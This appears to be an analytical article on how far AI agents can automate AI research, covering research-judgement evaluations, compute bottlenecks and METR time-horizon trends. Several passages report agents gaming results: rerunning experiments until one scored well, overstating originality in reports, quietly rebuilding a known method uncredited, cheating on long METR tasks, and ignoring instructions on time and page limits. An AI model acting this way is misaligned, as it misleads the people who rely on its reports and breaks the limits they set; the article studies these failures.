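The index has a further weakness, which is that Claude did much of the rating. The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends largely on whether a person's direction was close or high-level, and a model reading the records afterwards could easily get this wrong. Suppose it moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4 by mistake. If 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, the true percentage at AL4, $x$, would satisfy

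$$x + 0.1(90 - x) = 26$$

which makes it about 19% instead of 26%. A constant error of this kind couldn't explain the rise since February, though. It would have pushed the February figure above 1% as well, unless very little work was at AL3 then.

Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method for such measurements, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The outside evaluators could check the index by rating a sample of the same records.

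### From research intern to automated researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met this goal, according to its own measurements.

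OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI still intends the system to work under human supervision, so it could reach the target without achieving recursive self-improvement as Anthropic defines it.

The definition of an intern allows for a great deal of help, which agents received in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. In its November update, OpenAI estimates that the rate at which agents succeeded without help rose between March and October 2026, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents.

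A 35% success rate is still low for longer projects. If a project consisted of five such tasks in a row, and each succeeded or failed independently, agents working alone would complete all five about once in 190 attempts. Retrying after a failure would improve the odds, but only if the agents notice that they have failed.

Anthropic reports that in May 2026, Claude succeeded in 76% of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. A session counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. OpenAI also used an AI system to classify outcomes in its September report, and left out the uncertain ones. The two companies' figures aren't comparable because their engineers choose different work for their agents.

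The agents are useful to the people who direct them. In a small OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But according to R&D World, METR concluded in an outside assessment from June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol does not enable fully automated AI research and development.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can carry a project from an idea to a result, which success on separate tasks doesn't show. It has agents invent a training method and compares their method with one that people invented. In the first version, the human-invented method is SDPO, the self-distillation method in which a model learns from feedback on its own answers.

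Owen and Bye chose Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, and cut off their internet access. Each model received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat. The models had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep going until they succeeded or gave up.

Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on the most generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol could copy.

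Both agents reran experiments until one scored well, and wrote reports that made their work look more original than it was. A laboratory using such agents would need people to check every result, which would take up some of the time saved.

By the time the test was complete, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it in its report. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments. In a separate trial, Fable 5 received the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original result, so besides any shortage of ideas, the agents also had trouble making a known idea work.

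This is one project with a demanding target. Researchers publish the methods that worked, and many human attempts to beat a strong baseline also fail, so Fable 5 and Sol might have compared better with a typical human attempt than with a successful one.

### The shadow evaluation

InnovationEval still gives the agent a score to improve, but Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without one. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the researchers without seeing their findings.

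Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two questions, one about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other about how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model expects. For each, it had $3,000 to run itself and its subagents, further credits for GPU time, full control of a computer and internet access. When the agents submitted drafts that they themselves rated as weak rejects, Kirgis and colleagues extended the five-day deadline by a day.

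The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the one on tables scored 1, a strong rejection. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of a weak acceptance or better. Most of those asked had also expected the agents to get trapped in technical errors, but the agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired four rented GPU servers that kept crashing. People had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents.

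The failures came mostly from the agents' research decisions. The agents proposed hypotheses much like those the human researchers had started with, then rejected the ambitious ones after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods to compare, but it settled on the first method after five hours. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing, and concluded that no such signal would help. The researcher who graded the paper called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

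The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the human graders later named. But it listed serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave extra weight to the most lenient outside reviewing tool.

The two agents also had resources left to try something else. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent $1,130 and $1,235. Both ignored instructions on exploration time and paper length, and NeurIPS would have rejected both papers for exceeding its page limit.

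Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, these agents didn't inflate their results. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason is that they had no single score to maximize, so they had little to gain from rerunning an experiment until chance produced a good result.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Better software around the model might also have helped, but GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions when running in OpenAI's own Codex software. Developers have released several stronger models since.

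### Newer results from larger groups

A much larger experiment has since found a similar gap between doing research and having new ideas. Between August and November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, which published about one study each, mostly on AI. People chose the broad themes and budgets, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods.

Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with recent human papers without knowing which was which, according to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian site ixbt.com. They scored the agents' studies higher than the human papers for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00), but slightly lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45) and significance (7.04 against 7.34).

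The difference looks much bigger in a count of new ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or type of problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Left to themselves, the agents tended to choose small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. The high marks for rigour also need some caution, because running the agents' code revealed faults that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

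The newest models still fall short in ordinary research work, too. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### 129 decisions about what to do next

Anthropic's best evidence that research judgement is improving comes from much smaller decisions. The company collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it identified a moment when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track, for a total of 129 moments.

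Anthropic then showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

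These percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. Anthropic acknowledges this, and treats the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing models. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong decision, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This at least shows that the judge didn't automatically favour Claude.

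The two results give a rough idea of how a model would do over a whole project. If a share $q$ of a researcher's decisions resembled the poor ones and the rest resembled the strong ones, the judge would prefer the model's choice in a share

$$0.64q + 0.20(1-q)$$

of cases. This exceeds one half only if $q$ is above 0.68. A model would therefore have to work with someone who went wrong in more than two-thirds of decisions before it became the better guide overall. It could still be valuable as a second opinion when a researcher is stuck.

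The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points, so the true gain could be considerably smaller or larger than 13 points. The cases also involve choosing the next step in an investigation someone else had started. Choosing what to investigate is a different problem, and the outcome takes much longer to judge.

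### Will research judgement hold AI back?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the shadow evaluation, doubt that skill at checkable tasks will lead to broad self-improvement. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), they say they expect agents to bring rapid progress where results are easy to measure, such as making existing systems more efficient. They think open-ended research remains a bottleneck, and that others may appear once that one eases. Both are well known in this debate and acknowledge that their views could have influenced the study, so they recruited collaborators who disagreed with them.

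Those collaborators still disagree about whether the agents failed because they lacked creativity or because they became locked into an early conclusion and couldn't use the feedback they received. The second problem may be much easier to fix. Tan and colleagues got stalled agents to make progress again by deleting everything except each agent's best solution, but restarting wouldn't help an agent that had no better idea to begin with.

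Anthropic says great research judgement might need a new kind of model, not just more compute and data, but it thinks judgement is more likely another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. The rise from 51% to 64% and Codex's small part in the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra both fit this view. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long, while others said that agents still lacked research taste and produced "AI slop".

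Developers would need a way to train this skill. The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluation recognised many of the faults that the agents failed to avoid, so training a model with such reviews as the reward might improve its judgement. However, the agents' own reviewer rejected every draft and the human experts rejected both papers, so nobody knows whether that reviewer would have recognised a good paper. If it couldn't, a model trained on its verdicts would learn to satisfy the reviewer without doing better research.

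Anthropic also argues that judgement may matter less than people assume. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, work that Claude does well. Anthropic estimates that setting direction makes up less than 10% of the work. If that share were 5% and stayed at human speed, then by Amdahl's law the whole process could become up to 20 times faster if AI sped up everything else without limit. People would still choose the direction, so development would be much faster but not fully autonomous.

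InnovationEval is a difficult case for this argument. SDPO is an incremental improvement to an existing kind of training, and the agents had a clear score to aim for, yet they fell far short of it. The shadow evaluation is also a problem for the argument, because the agents' worst decisions were ordinary ones that come up throughout a project, such as how much data to test an idea on and when to drop it. Anthropic itself describes daily research as largely a chain of next-step decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a single-digit share for judgement unless models can make most of the small decisions well.

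How much agents' poor judgement matters depends on how companies improve their models. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that work requires open-ended research and how much consists of raising scores on existing metrics. The more of the work that consists of raising scores, the further a company could get with agents that have poor judgement but enough chips to test many ideas.

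## Computing power for experiments as a limit on research

Agents can make up for poor research judgement by testing many ideas, but only if they have enough chips to run the tests. Even researchers with excellent judgement need some tests, because no theory reliably predicts how a change in data, design or training method will affect a large model.

If a company's chips can run 20 experiments a week and its 200 researchers already propose more than that, adding 20,000 AI researchers would produce far more proposals but still only 20 experiments a week. The AI researchers could choose and prepare those experiments better, but most of their own ideas would have to wait. More chips would shorten the wait, but the world's AI computing power takes more than half a year to double.

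AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues, however, think inference is still a small part of research costs.

### Where research compute goes

Final training runs account for a small part of the compute that companies use for research and development. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly 10% paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

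Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute spending when they went public. For each released model, they estimated how much computation the final training run needed and how much it would cost to rent the chips. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, had direct measurements for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

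| Developer | Research compute | Share used for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Allen Institute, Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |

The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain, because about 40% of the company's final training cost comes from one model that could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. The Olmo figure leaves out another 4.9 million chip-hours, on a different kind of chip, that the institute used to generate data. At the French laboratory Kyutai, training the final version of the speech model Moshi caused only about 4% of the project's environmental impact, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026).

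The share of compute used for final runs may be shrinking as training gets more complicated. In earlier work on models with simpler training, Morrison's group found that development took about half of the compute, compared with 82% for Olmo 3. Each added stage of training brings its own settings and data to test. Experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the compute for Olmo 3's pre-training, but more than 91% for every stage of post-training.

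A company therefore can't free much compute for experiments by training fewer final models. If OpenAI had skipped its final runs in 2024, it would have had only about a ninth more compute for everything else. These figures show that companies consider experiments worth a great deal of money, but they don't show whether more or better researchers could get the same results with fewer chips.

### How well labour can replace compute

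Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same amount of research at the lowest cost will use $\sigma$% more compute per worker. In the standard formula, with equal weights on compute $K$ and labour $L$, the amount of research is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

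Let $K$ and $L$ both start at 1, so that $F$ is also 1, and keep compute fixed. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes $\sqrt{KL}$, and 100 times the labour gives 10 times the research. At an elasticity of 0.5, it becomes

$$F = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{2K} + \frac{1}{2L}}$$

In this case, 100 times the labour gives 1.98 times the research, and no amount of labour can more than double it. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law when half of a job gets faster and the other half doesn't.

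| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on research speed, though the ceiling can be very high. Research speed also depends on the weight given to each input. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute at about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. With that weight on compute and an elasticity of 1, 100 times the labour would produce only 4.6 times the research if compute stayed fixed.

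One study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such figures are a poor guide to AI research. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. AI researchers can also test ideas on smaller models, which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Forethought's best guess for AI research is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, based on judgement and conversations with AI researchers rather than measurement.

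### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, with estimates of staff numbers, wages, the rental price of compute and research compute. If companies bought much more compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages, that would suggest compute can easily replace labour.

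The first specification uses the raw amount of compute and gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, 100 times the labour would produce about 35 times the research, and adding more labour would keep increasing research without limit. The second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, and gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers produce no additional research without extra experiments.

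A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and a company responds by buying 100 times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity measured in raw compute is 2, because a tenfold change in relative price led to a $10^2$-fold change in the ratio of compute to researchers. But if the company's largest model now also takes 100 times as much compute to train, each researcher can run no more full-size experiments than before. The elasticity is then 0 when measured in full-size experiments, because each experiment costs ten times as much and yet the company hasn't replaced any of them with labour.

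The data are too weak to settle which specification is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, so the second specification has no real variation in the quantity it is meant to test. The Olmo figures suggest that the ratio can change a lot, since development used about as much compute as the final runs in the earlier project and 4.6 times as much for Olmo 3.

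The first estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the level at which a ceiling appears, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. Many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They cite the poor data and say it is unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as final training runs grow. Theoretical work hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves limits on experimental compute to future research.

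### Improvements that need large scale

If the best ideas work only in large models, researchers need bigger experiments as models grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such ideas among past improvements in algorithmic efficiency. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

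Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without several of the main innovations of that period. Together, the innovations reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate gains. Even with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total reduction was still less than a factor of 100.

Comparisons of designs at different scales showed much larger gains. The Transformer replaced the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, and its advantage grew with scale. At a fairly high prediction error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. At a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much.

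Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The switch to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data contributed a factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88% of the total.

The extrapolation is very long, since the largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters. The result is also sensitive to how well the LSTM was tuned, and the study didn't test better data or reinforcement learning. But a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also found that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

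Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme example to show what could happen if training compute stopped growing. Let capability be

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ at 10, improving $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Improving $A$ further to 1,000 adds nothing. If $T$ then doubles to 20, capability jumps to 400, because the model can use more of what the algorithms offer.

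Real algorithms probably don't have such a sharp cut-off. But if most gains depend on scale, a shortage of compute would slow progress, because researchers would find fewer of the improvements that appear only in large models and benefit less from the ones they already knew.

### Getting more from each experiment

Forethought argues that research needs experiments, and that AI can reduce the computing power each one takes. An algorithm that is twice as efficient lets researchers train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips. AI systems could also stop unpromising runs early and catch bugs before a run starts.

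Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Removing this waste would free some computing power for more experiments, but the gain would come only once.

More efficient inference would help too, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of answers. Generating answers took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. The chips that updated the model were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for those answers. Faster inference would speed up reinforcement learning experiments, and it would also free up chips because AI researchers would need fewer of them to run.

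The best evidence that AI can choose experiments well comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested 20 models on eight research problems, such as selecting pre-training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

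Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as this baseline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. For leading models, this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. A researcher who needs less than half the compute for the same result effectively has more than twice as many chips. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a 2.3-fold gain would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.6 times the original research speed without new hardware.

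More thinking can also reduce the need for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it used compute an estimated 1.38 times as efficiently, but the total cost was 53% higher. The confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes the possibility of no improvement.

The tasks favoured AI because the models could check their progress quickly and reliably. When two models worked on four of the tasks without access to the scoring method, their efficiency fell by roughly half, though this drop wasn't statistically significant. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The quality of the final results has also improved much more slowly than efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months. AI may therefore reduce the compute needed for routine improvements long before it does the same for new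 ideas.

Agents that design experiments badly gain little from extra compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that an agent repeated eight research projects on much faster chips without consistent improvement. Its average score from an automated reviewer fell from 4.51 to 4.26. A shortage of chips will probably limit research more as agents get better at designing experiments.

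### Learning about large models from small ones

Researchers could avoid much of the wait for computing power if small experiments reliably predicted what happens in large models. With tests at a thousandth of full size, a company could run 1,000 experiments for the compute of one full-size run. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ratio doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the small experiments still have to grow along with the full-size model. To remove it, researchers would have to keep learning from experiments at smaller and smaller fractions of full size.

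Forethought thinks algorithmic progress could continue with few experiments near full size. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past decade, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this argument. If many measured gains came from using the same algorithms at larger scale, growth in compute could have hidden a slowdown in the discovery of new algorithms.

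Their study also gives some support to Forethought's view, since it detected the Transformer's growing advantage using very small models. Researchers may be able to spot an idea that works better at scale by testing it at several small sizes and looking at the trend. But such trends can mislead. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used them to work out how to divide compute between model size and data, and later studies found that they had recommended too little data for large models, partly because they had used small models.

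Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for why past improvements favoured large scale. Because companies expected to have more compute every year, they had good reason to look for algorithms that would make use of it. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for algorithms that work better at the existing scale. Historical data can't show how many such algorithms exist, because compute kept growing throughout the period.

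### An experiment that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much progress each makes. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well, giving some teams more researchers, some more compute, and some more of both. Using AI labour for this would cost less than hiring people. Companies could spend even less by asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

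Doubling the staff, however, would be a weak test of how easily labour can substitute for computing power. If the two have equal weights, research output would rise by 41% at an elasticity of substitution of 1 and by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, a difference that would be hard to detect among a few teams. With 100 times the labour, output would rise tenfold at an elasticity of 1 but only about twofold at 0.5. Only AI agents could make such a large increase in labour practical. If they weren't good enough at research, a small gain in output might reflect a shortage of useful ideas rather than a shortage of chips.

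The experiment would also have to cover models of different sizes, to show whether larger models need larger experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing separately whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Few organisations could do this for the most advanced models, because the final test would need as much compute as training one of them.

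## Whether AI progress has sped up so far

Nobody has run such an experiment, so researchers have to infer AI's effect from how fast models are improving. Discussions of that pace often mix up three claims: that researchers produce more with AI, that models are improving faster than before, and that AI's help is the reason. Researchers could produce more without improving the next model if the extra work added little. Models could also improve faster only because companies bought more chips.

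Most of the figures companies publish, such as the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic, concern the first claim. A poll of 101 research staff at OpenAI implies a smaller gain. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an ixbt.com article, the company asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate rests on staff opinion about output and doesn't show whether better models arrive sooner.

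### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of how fast models improve is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. In simplified form, the curve is

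$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta$ at 1, a model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A model's horizon is the task length at which it has an even chance of success on average, but its chance varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, yet it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near that length and failed every time on another third. The human times used to measure task length also come from people new to the project, who are slower than those who know it well.

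METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which covered 170 tasks and 13 models. GPT-2 (2019) failed every task that took people more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) had a horizon of 59 minutes, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). METR has since added longer tasks and re-estimated the trend. In the most recent estimate, from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

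| METR's estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| First study, models from 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Larger task suite, models since 2023 | 129 days | 7-fold |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

A constant doubling time would mean steady progress on this measure, so the shorter doubling time is evidence of a speed-up. But much of the change came early, as the first study already found that horizons were doubling about every three months in 2024. The 129-day estimate, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports, has a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, which includes 3.6 months (about 110 days). The figures therefore show a clear speed-up compared with the years before 2024 but are only weak evidence of another one since. AI's help with coding can't explain much of the early change, because Claude was writing only a few per cent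 of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less, and models had nearly exhausted even the expanded suite by early 2026, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR then warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues have since used harder tasks to measure horizons of up to 27 hours. Such tasks are expensive to make, since having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work.

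Cheating also distorts the results for long tasks. METR reviewed runs that had passed tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the successes illegitimate, according to Metavert.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%, though individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than 3.6 months.

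A larger uncertainty is whether the trend applies to work that a program can't score. The November report included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the OpenAI workplace data that Naam uses, the length of tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

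### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale by combining many benchmarks, which makes it less dependent on a single set of tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes how to build a scale like this for mathematics. The chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

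where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the models' answers, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they took mostly different tests. It then rescales the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

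In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration in the ECI, METR's time horizons, the mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later models' scores. A pair of straight lines was the best fit for every measure except WeirdML, with one line for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

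Epoch AI found no acceleration on the WeirdML benchmark. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained their models for those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

Since late 2024 the ECI has risen about 14 points a year, or 70% of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. OpenAI's internal version has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference is small, and the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so it isn't good evidence of a further speed-up.

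A point near the top of the scale also may not represent the same improvement as a point near the bottom. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does. Stretching the upper part of a scale can turn steady progress into acceleration without changing the order of the models.

### Anthropic's unreleased models

The strongest evidence of a recent speed-up comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic, which could include unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that, on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of "around twice" is less precise, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

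The unreleased models affect the result. An earlier Anthropic estimate, which did not include the newest of them, was 1.7. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi considers the acceleration obvious but accepts that the public models alone could also be read as showing a single jump, Claude Mythos, with the pace otherwise unchanged.

According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but calls this figure very uncertain. If that means 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It also warns that its index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

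### Algorithmic efficiency

If AI were speeding up research, algorithmic efficiency should be growing faster. The published estimates can't show whether it is, because they are averages over long periods. The gain of 2.5-fold a year in reaching GPT-2's level covers 2019 to 2026. For 2012 to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate is 2.1-fold a year, and the older estimate they re-examined is about 2.5-fold.

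Such averages would hide a recent change. Six years of 2.3-fold annual growth followed by one year of fivefold growth would give roughly the same 700-fold total for GPT-2's level as seven years of steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns.

### Shorter gaps between models

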